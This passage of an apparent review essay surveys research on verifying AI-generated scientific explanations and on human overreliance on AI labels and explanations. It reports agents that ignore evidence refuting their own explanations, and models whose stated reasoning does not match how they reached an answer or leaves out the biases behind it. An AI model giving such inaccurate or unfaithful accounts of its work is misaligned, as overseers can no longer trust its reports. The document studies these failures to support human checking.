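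Seeing an agent correct somebody else's mistake is therefore weak evidence that it has checked its own explanation just as carefully.

### Testing an explanation under new conditions

Eulig proposes a regime-shift test. A regime is a range of conditions under which a system behaves in a particular way. The Gemini 2.5 Flash episode with prompt B shows how the test works.

1. Extract the mechanism from the report. The agent claimed that particle showers make electron events more spread out than muon events at every distance.
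2. Derive a signed prediction, meaning a statement of which value will be larger, for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to form its explanation. The agent's claim fitted the data at 10 metres, so the prediction is that electrons will also have the larger σ at 20 metres.
3. Find the data for that condition, or run the simulation once more. The agent already had a run at 20 metres, with a σ of 10.25 nanoseconds for muons and 9.10 for electrons.
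4. Compare the two. The prediction fails, so a person should review the explanation before anyone accepts claims that depend on it.

The prediction also fails at 25 metres, where the values are 8.84 for muons and 6.61 for electrons. Eulig's test flags four of the seven cases: this one, two other Gemini episodes, and the Claude agent that claimed a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds.

The three cases with a relative window need a companion recomputation, in which the checker calculates an established measure of the same effect from the same data and compares it with the explanation. Here, the absolute window shows that muons have the sharper start, which refutes the agents' account. This check works only if somebody already knows the right quantity to calculate, so it suits repeating known work. The regime-shift test needs only the agent's own claim and can be used on a new discovery.

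Both tests can refute an explanation but not confirm it, because a wrong explanation may also predict the right result. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues more generally that incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations yet imply different effects of an intervention.

 

This 2026 position paper adds that language models tend to turn such an ambiguity into one fluent story. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives an example from simulated worlds with altered physics. In one world, drag grew with speed to the power 1.6. An agent proposed a power of about 1.0, yet its forecasts of motion it had not seen were accurate enough to pass. The forecasts passed in all five such trials, but only one agent had found the right law. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent in another simulated world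 that had explored only mild conditions. It matched every test trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force. The condition in step 2 should therefore be one where rival explanations predict different results, which may require a new measurement.

A failed prediction is not conclusive either if the data are noisy. At 25 metres, even the correct early-photon fraction gave the wrong order in 11 of 26 single runs, so a test based on one run at that distance would often flag the right explanation. One of the seven cases has this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompt D, claimed that the muon's long track gives it the larger σ. The test flagged this claim because the agent's run at 25 metres gave 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the larger σ at that distance. The explanation is still wrong, because the spread comes mainly from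 late photons, but the test flagged it because of a chance fluctuation. Repeating the run before rejecting an explanation would guard against this.

Together, the two tests flag all seven cases, but this is not a detection rate, because Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes and knew which errors they had to catch. Measuring a detection rate would require running the tests on new episodes and also counting the sound explanations they flag by mistake.

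The study also covers only one simulation, and Eulig classified every episode alone, although anyone can repeat the calculations with the public simulation data. The Gemini agents ran in different software from the Claude agents, so differences between them may not come from the models. Eulig claims only that this failure exists, and five episodes per prompt are too few to estimate how common it is.

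The models are also old by now. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested newer ones in a simulated world with altered laws. An AI judge decided separately whether each report gave the correct law and whether the agent's exploration supported it. Claude Opus 5 gave the correct law in 16.7% of cases, but the judge found adequate support in none of its reports. GPT-6 Astra was correct slightly more often, at 19.0%, but had adequate support in 97.6% of its reports. Seven of the models scored zero for support, so the standard may have been strict, but GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that poor support is not inevitable in these systems.

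### Where the reasoning breaks down

Eulig's agents had evidence against their explanations but did not use it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which agents fail in this way. They simulated organisms, each with a network of 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits, and gave each one a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects on the traits. It then had to name the fault before proposing a repair. All the names were invented, so familiar gene names could not mislead the agents as they had in Zhang and Li's tests.

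Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored only 55% and 35% on naming the fault. A model can repair an organism without identifying the fault because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another.

Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate the result of every possible experiment, including those that no agent ran. In 53 of 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Some organisms had a rival explanation that fitted at first but that experiments could rule out. In 91% of sessions with these organisms, agents ran at least one experiment that separated the true fault from a rival, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested in three ways whether the gene G008 was at fault, and each result pointed to the true fault instead. The agent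 ran 14 more experiments, blamed G008 anyway, and then repaired the organism.

The researchers next gave seven models the complete logs of earlier sessions and two candidate faults to choose between. When the log also included each fault's predicted result for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88–100% of the time. Without those predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%. The models could compare predictions with results but had trouble working out the predictions themselves.

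That is the second step of Eulig's test, so an agent that applies the test to its own explanation may derive the wrong prediction and pass itself. It is safer for a person or an independent simulation to supply the prediction. The models were also poor at recognizing uninformative results. When the predicted values for two faults were nearly the same, the models usually picked the fault with the closer value, and only 30–53% of their answers correctly said that the result could not distinguish between the two.

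Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the causal gene identified it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for agents that had changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may help, but agents that already suspected the causal gene may have tested it more thoroughly. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that their failure rates apply to real biology.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues found similar behaviour in more realistic tasks (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, including molecular simulation and chemical analysis. In 68% of the records they analysed, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Only 26% showed an agent revising a belief after evidence refuted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps, so these figures depend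 on its judgment. Agents ignored results more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), so some of the ignored results probably needed no response.

### Whether stated reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Asking an agent how it arrived at an explanation may not reveal that the explanation is faulty, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong too. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but when asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition in some other way. In a harder problem that involved the cosine of a large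 number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

This also happens with ordinary questions not designed to trick the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models justified answers without disclosing the biases behind them. Models trained to reason at length before answering still did this, but less often.

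Stated reasoning is not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the benefit as

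NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain and A is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has supplied 9 of the 30 missing points, and the NSG is 30%. Across 18 models it ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning.

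But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, saying it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. These were short yes-or-no questions, so the percentages may not hold for a long data analysis.

Eulig describes the agents' stated reasoning as their real reasoning, but acknowledges not having verified this. The classification of the episodes doesn't depend on whether this is true, because the muon data refute an agent's written explanation whether it sincerely followed bad physics or reached its answer in one way and justified it in another. Anyone deciding whether to believe a claim about mechanism should therefore test it against the data. The agent's account of its reasoning is mainly useful for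 deciding what to test.

### Accuracy by kind of statement in Kosmos

Unlike Eulig's problem, most research questions have no known solution. Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers, and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

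| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |

Given the total of 102 statements, these percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 interpretive statements, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. Kosmos was probably less accurate at interpretation than at analysis, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, on reports they considered representative. They suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it made claims that were too strong.

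In one run, Kosmos received chemical measurements from the brains of mice. Researchers had put some of the mice into a cold, torpor-like state that protects the brain. Kosmos's estimates for the 15 most important compounds agreed almost perfectly with the human team's (R² = 0.998), and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides. The data could not settle this, because they recorded how much of each compound was present, not how fast the cells were making it.

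Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cells. One plausible hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The data came from only four cell lines and showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.40). When the researchers replaced the five repair genes with random sets of five genes, 75.6% of the sets gave a correlation at least as strong. They call the hypothesis refuted, but with only four cell lines, it is more accurate to say that the data do not support it.

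The data gave much more support to another Kosmos hypothesis, that the activity of the gene CDO1 predicts part of the radiation response in breast cancer cells. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes matched that. The evidence was mixed for the third hypothesis, that a set of 12 genes can predict the return of prostate cancer. All three came with fluent explanations, so a reader could not have told from the writing which hypothesis the data supported best.

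Edison Scientific has since rebuilt Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version as an agent that writes code and discusses its approach with the user as it works. The paper gives no new accuracy figures for each kind of statement, so the 57.9% applies only to the 2025 version.

### When the result is enough

For some purposes, nobody needs to know whether the explanation is right. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a medical refrigerator is about to get too warm. If the software gives reliable warnings in a long trial on that refrigerator, it hardly matters whether its explanation of the compressor's behavior is correct. Eulig accepts this argument for judging an AI by its results alone, provided the system will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested. Checking the mechanism would then add work for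 little benefit.

The argument weakens when the conditions change. If the hospital moves the software to a refrigerator with a different defrost cycle, the old trial no longer shows that the warnings will be reliable, but a wrong theory of the compressor may lead staff to trust them anyway. Scientific claims usually extend beyond the tested conditions. The method used by the agents with the relative window worked at 10 metres, and testing it on new events at that distance would have confirmed this.

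Judging only results may also affect what models learn. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes training that rewarded models for correct answers to physics problems. For the mechanisms they learned, the models became more accurate on problems where a familiar formula no longer applies, without a meaningful loss on problems where it does. But they became worse at judging whether a formula applied, and someone who looked only at the answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

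## Why people keep an AI's conclusion when the data contradict it

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI's label for each patient in a series, along with outcomes that contradicted the labels. The physicians generally followed the labels anyway, and most came to believe what the labels implied.

### Labels that the recoveries contradicted

The physicians imagined treating an invented rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to the drug, which was supposedly high for 30 patients and low for the other 30. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness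 for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

The researchers define effectiveness as

effectiveness = recovery rate with treatment − recovery rate without treatment

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both labels. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

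| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels would have hurt patients, even though the physicians' average rating for the low-sensitivity group was almost exactly right. The average physician treated about ten fewer patients in that group than in the other. Going without the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more patients would have stayed ill.

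In the first experiment, physicians who were more sceptical of AI did not appear less likely to keep its conclusion. They rated this AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither a physician's rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

### How acting on a label distorts the evidence

The physicians' own decisions determined what they saw. These are the approximate results for an average physician in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect.

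| | Highly sensitive (30) | Low sensitivity (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23, of whom 16 recovered | 11, of whom 8 recovered |
| Untreated | 7, of whom 5 recovered | 19, of whom 13 recovered |

Sixteen of the 23 treated patients recovered, but the seven untreated patients recovered at the same rate, so the recoveries are not evidence that the drug worked. The physician could easily overlook this because so few patients were untreated. The physician also saw twice as many treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group as in the other, but only because twice as many in that group received the drug.

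In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the false label look true. The drug worked, and they gave it to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 17 of the others, so about 19 patients recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who compared those totals would have concluded that the AI was right. They would have had to compare only the treated patients to see that 70% recovered in both groups.

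An AI's conclusion can skew what people observe by influencing where they look. Suppose an AI labels one of two medical refrigerators unreliable, and staff then check that refrigerator's display ten times a day and the other's twice. They will catch more warm spells in the first refrigerator even if both warm up equally often and the temperature loggers inside show no difference.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that three biases work together. Automation bias leads the physician to accept the label. Confirmation bias then leads the physician to use the drug mainly where it should work best, which skews the evidence. Frequent treatment combined with frequent recovery then produces a causal illusion, a belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective, with a correlation of 0.23 for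 the "highly sensitive" group and 0.57 for the other group. These correlations fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a physician who already believed in the drug would also have prescribed more of it.

With only seven untreated patients to compare, chance could make a useless drug look fairly good, and a physician who treated all 30 patients had no untreated ones in that group for comparison. These errors would mostly cancel out across 118 physicians, but some error would remain even if everyone counted perfectly, because the scale did not allow negative ratings. By a rough calculation, that remaining error would be about 8 points, far below the actual rating of 67.6.

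A physician who ignored the labels and treated half of each group would have had 15 treated and 15 untreated patients in each, and would have been much more likely to notice the truth. Withholding a promising drug to learn about it raises ethical problems in a real clinic, but someone analysing stored data can usually make the equivalent comparison without harming anyone.

### How much of this is due to AI

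The experiments did not include a group without labels or a group whose labels came from a human. They therefore show that a false classification can outweigh contrary evidence, but not that it has more influence when it comes from an AI. The same researchers had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users, in a study that did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI.

The labels also explain only part of the error in the second experiment. They can account for the 20-point gap between the two groups, but the physicians rated a useless drug 47.2 even for patients who supposedly responded poorly to it. Earlier research that didn't involve AI has found that people are especially likely to believe in ineffective treatments when most patients recover on their own.

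Following the labels may even have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but they argue that the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. That seems right, because a physician can follow a protocol and still notice that its predictions are wrong.

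In practice, clinicians know their patients' histories and have more than two options, so the effect may differ in size. The participants also came from an online survey platform and confirmed their own profession, although they reported an average of 13.1 years of experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second.

### Adding an explanation

The physicians saw only labels, but a language model usually gives reasons as well. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad reasons help readers notice a bad answer, in a study of 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital.

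Each student read 15 cases and chose among five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points according to how likely each drug was to be correct. The student then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases. Half of the students also saw the model's explanation. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of points given to the correct drug.

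| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this the AI transparency paradox. In another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the effects are 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the directions match.

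The researchers attribute this to the model writing equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug for his blood fats. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%, listed his laboratory values next to their targets, and argued that patients at such high risk should get a statin first. A student can't tell from the wording whether the answer matches the answer key.

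To measure how much credit the students gave the AI, the researchers compared their answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new share = pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

Here p is the share of points that the student first gave to the recommended drug, μ is the AI's accuracy, and 4 is the number of other drugs. With p = 0.30 and μ = 0.73, the new share should be 0.82. A student who moves to 0.90 is treating the AI as if it were right 84% of the time.

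When the advice was right, students without an explanation acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate, and students with one as if it were 88.2%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. The students gave the AI too much credit even without an explanation, and an explanation added 3 or 4 percentage points.

Explanations also made students more certain of wrong advice. The researchers measured certainty as the sum of the squared shares of points, which is 0.2 for an even spread and 1 when one drug gets all the points. After wrong advice, certainty was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. A student who places 94% of the points on a single drug scores about 0.886.

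Some students saw only the recommended drug, while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, as in the heart patient's case. When the advice was wrong, students who saw probabilities scored higher than those who saw a single recommendation, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities made the harm worse, because explanations then lowered scores by 6.6 points instead of 3.1. But their figures also support a more favorable view of probabilities, because the larger drop was from a higher starting score and the difference between the two drops is small enough to be chance.

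### When explanations do more good than harm

Explanations improved the medical students' accuracy overall, by 3.3 points, because the advice was usually right. Whether an explanation helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. If it adds g points to accuracy when the AI is right and removes h points when it is wrong, the two effects balance at

break-even accuracy = h / (g + h)

For the medical students, this is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or 44%. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would help whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time.

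Other research groups report less favourable figures. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell skin cancers from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a language model.

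| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, compared with people's accuracy without the AI. The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the answer alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so adding the explanation improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than 58% of the time.

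In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a trial with 111 early-stage medical students. According to EndoAI (2026), a website that covers medical AI, students made the right diagnosis 21% of the time without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Their confidence on a three-point scale rose from 1.42 to about 1.9 with either kind of explanation. At these rates, explanations would have to be correct 86% of the time for students to do as well as they did without them. But the gain from correct explanations was so small that it may not be real, and if it isn't, explanations would have to be correct every time.

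These three figures (44%, 58% and 86%) come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of expertise. They also describe average cases, and a case where the data already contradict the AI is not average. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its reports on a refrigerator, but the log rules out the cause given in today's report. The 90% rate is then little guide to whether today's report is right, and a persuasive explanation is much more likely than usual to do harm.

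GPT-4o is an old model, and so is GPT-4V, which wrote the explanations for Xu and colleagues. Their instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone. Newer models are right more often, which improves the average result, but their wrong explanations may be no easier to recognize, and better writing could make them harder to spot.

### Fluency and the feeling of understanding

People often judge what someone knows by how they speak, and hesitation can be a useful warning. Language models often don't give that warning. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that models can state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Consistent answers can mislead too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes earlier work in which people responded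 more to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct.

An explanation can also change how people see the evidence. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a harmless, irregular mole can also show some of it, so a person who checks the photograph may find it and take it as confirmation. The explanations rarely included invented signs and more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see.

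Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, distinguished between feeling that you understand an AI and being able to predict what it will do. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes based on a small peak or valley hidden among similar-looking bumps. A heatmap marked the part of the line that had supposedly decided the class, but in three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly off the true location. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's choice for 20 new lines.

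| Overlap between the heatmap and the true location | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the people in the bottom two groups had learned almost nothing. Yet 40% of one group and 37% of the other agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps. Self-ratings tracked performance only in the group with correct heatmaps. Readers' feeling that they understand an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is right, at least when they have no other knowledge to test it against.

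Baer and colleagues did not measure trust, and they had no group without heatmaps, so their results do not show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. Even with correct explanations, only 12 of the 23 people in the top group who predicted at least 16 of the 20 choices could name the right pattern.

### Warnings and sources

Many AI products carry a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested several forms of warning about language models that give health information. The warnings lowered people's trust in the models but left their confidence in deciding when to rely on one almost unchanged, at 3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without. The experiment measured how confident people felt, so it doesn't show whether they decided any better.

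People can trust an AI less and still rely on its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that broke a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and showed the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used this interface, but they relied on its answers about as much as before. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest change in reliance. Some participants also had little time to edit the answers, so they may have had doubts they couldn't act on.

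According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarizes earlier experiments, access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust in an answer when the sources give it little support. A citation helps readers who open it, but may only make the answer look better supported to those who don't.

### People also reject good advice

In Xu and colleagues' test, untrained participants followed some of the AI's errors and rejected some of its correct answers. They scored 75.8% with its help, but would have scored 83.3% if they had copied all of its answers.

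The same study gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, and they could list up to three possibilities. For the four main diseases, the AI was right in about 80% of cases. With its help, the physicians' first choice was right about 33% of the time, up from 11.5%, and the right disease was among their three choices about 60% of the time. So even when the AI gave the right answer, many physicians did not put it first, and some did not list it at all.

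Xu and colleagues emphasize that wrong AI answers hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which could not fall much because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help. Better evidence that experience protects people is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. Experience did not help the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, where the disease was fictitious and nobody had relevant knowledge. Both results make sense if people resist an AI's error by comparing it with what they already know.

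An AI label can also make people trust advice less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, everyone read the same medical advice, but some believed it came from a physician and others believed an AI had been involved. The second group rated the advice less reliable and was less willing to follow it. Participants were judging written scenarios, and people may act differently when they need an answer.

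Research on explanations in medical imaging is also more positive than the experiments above. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions and only one reported worse ones. This is compatible with the transparency paradox, because an explanation can improve decisions on average and still make the AI's errors more harmful. Only six studies in the review looked at safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

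Sometimes a person should defer to the AI. Suppose one of Khanna and colleagues' students puts 62% probability on one drug and divides the rest equally among the other four, and the AI recommends one of those four. By the formula above, the student should now put 53% on the AI's choice. A student who started with 90% on the first drug should put only 22% on it. How much a person should defer depends on how good their own evidence is, and a complete log of the event in question is usually much better evidence than a hunch.

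### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People are often advised to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, because an answer they have already seen can act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order matters. Half of the participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, while the others saw it from the start.

Whether the AI came first made no clear difference to final accuracy for untrained people or physicians. But more people were fully deferential when it did, meaning that they were wrong on every photograph the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, treats this as a vulnerability among the physicians. However, each physician saw only two or three photographs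 that the AI got wrong, and someone with 11.5% accuracy would usually miss all of those without any AI. The measure therefore probably counts some physicians as deferential who didn't know the answer.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's advice does not prevent over-reliance. All of Khanna and colleagues' students did so, and they still gave the advice too much weight. Among students whose first answer was right and who then received wrong advice, those who saw no explanation ended with 35.7% of their points on the right drug, compared with 21.3% for those who also read an explanation.

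Hiding the AI's answer altogether has clearer effects, but people may then overlook problems. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. On diagnoses that the AI usually got wrong, the clinicians were 66% accurate without it and 56% accurate when they saw its predictions. When the system hid those predictions and told them it was leaving the decision to them, accuracy returned to 64%. However, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians who had no AI. They may have taken the missing predictions as a sign that nothing was wrong.

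The researchers also knew the right diagnoses, so they could choose which predictions to hide. A system in real use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Hiding every prediction until the person has decided removes the need for that estimate. It also keeps a missing prediction from misleading the person, because the delay is the same for every case.

There is only weak evidence that writing down a judgement before reading the AI's conclusion makes people more accurate, but it does let them see afterwards whether the AI changed their judgement and ask what new evidence justified the change. For example, a technician who notes "one short rise, back to normal in twenty minutes" before reading that the compressor failed has a specific contradiction to resolve. If the technician reads the AI's explanation first, the same readings may look like the start of a breakdown. Analysts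 can often also recompute a disputed figure, which these tasks did not allow.

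## Recomputing an AI's analysis from the original data

An analyst with the original file can check an AI's answer in two ways. They can check the procedure by reading the AI's explanation and code to find out what it did. They can also check the data by looking at the original table, the intermediate tables and the result to see whether the values make sense.

Gu and colleagues, who described the shop with the miscounted returns, watched 22 professional analysts do both. Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code, had answered ten questions about real datasets, eight of them incorrectly. The analysts reviewed its answers, knowing that an answer might be wrong. They could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI anything.

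In 41 of 52 reviews, the reviewers began by checking the procedure. They often turned to the data once something looked suspicious. Checking the procedure and checking the data both caught errors.

| The AI's error | How an analyst caught it |
|---|---|
| It left "Nivea Men" out of a ranking of Nivea products | Saw the other brand name in the data table |
| It filtered flights in the wrong order | Read the written explanation |
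| It took a column of flags headed "2021" for hotel rankings from that year | Read the AI's stated assumption about the column |
| It used the lowest single fare instead of the lowest average fare | Worked out the steps independently, then saw that the AI had skipped the average |

Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions about the data, which it did for some questions but not others.

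Some analysts looked at the data and still accepted a wrong answer. One went through the shop's orders by hand, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and approved the AI's result because it matched. Another doubted a table of incoming flights, compared it with the explanation and code, and decided that it "looked more or less correct". Quick checks can also mislead, as in one task where the AI's percentages added up to 100 in one direction even though it had calculated them the wrong way round.

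This is an early study of a 2023 tool. The analysts worked on unfamiliar data, and the researchers were studying their behaviour, so the results do not show which kind of check catches more errors.

In a follow-up study, *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten researchers analyze their own data with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis. Spatial biologists study where cells lie in tissue. Software outlines the cells in a microscope image and measures each one, so a bad outline affects every number calculated from it.

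All ten went back to the images, and none thought that a full explanation plus the code would be enough to trust a result they could not see. One suspected that the agent had removed background light badly, compared its output with the original image, and found that the agent was right. Another biologist saw unusually large cells in the image and plausibly attributed them to the tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the outlines.

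The researchers recorded participants recomputing a number only twice, and dropped the category. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the sessions allowed about an hour for analysis and one participant needed 24 minutes just to get a working view of the images.

### When people see only the explanation

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals who could not read code. The participants read explanations of eight AI analyses of a hypothetical television company's sales. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would earn a bonus.

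No flaw was obvious to everyone, and the whole group missed some serious ones. Five of the ten participants noticed that one analysis tested only a price of $1,000 when it should have looked for the best price between $800 and $1,200. Most participants did not object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, although spotting this flaw takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics. One executive complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results".

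In a second survey of 18 people, eight of the nine who saw the explanation as separate steps caught the price error, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternative methods listed for each step. These groups are too small to settle which format is better. The explanations came from Llama 3.1, an old model, and the researchers had corrected them by hand to match the code. In ordinary use, the explanation itself may be wrong, which makes the reader's task harder.

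Even a perfect reader can find only the errors that an explanation reveals. Some errors leave no trace in it.

### Comparing the file before and after

MIDAS's *Validation and Interpretation of AI-Assisted Analysis*, a teaching chapter for researchers, warns that code can run without errors and still be incorrect. It recommends comparing the data before and after processing and confirming that the sample size is as expected. This works best if someone records basic facts about the file before the AI processes it.

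Suppose a hospital asks an agent for the average temperature of two medical refrigerators. Refrigerator A has the six readings from the earlier example, which range from 4.1 to 6.8 °C. Refrigerator B has readings of 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.1 °C and one missing value, so the file has 12 rows.

The agent joins the readings to a service table to add service dates, matching rows by refrigerator. A technician has serviced refrigerator A twice and refrigerator B once. Each reading from A matches two service entries, so it appears twice in the joined table.

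| | Original file | After the join |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 12 | 18 |
| Unit | °C | °C |
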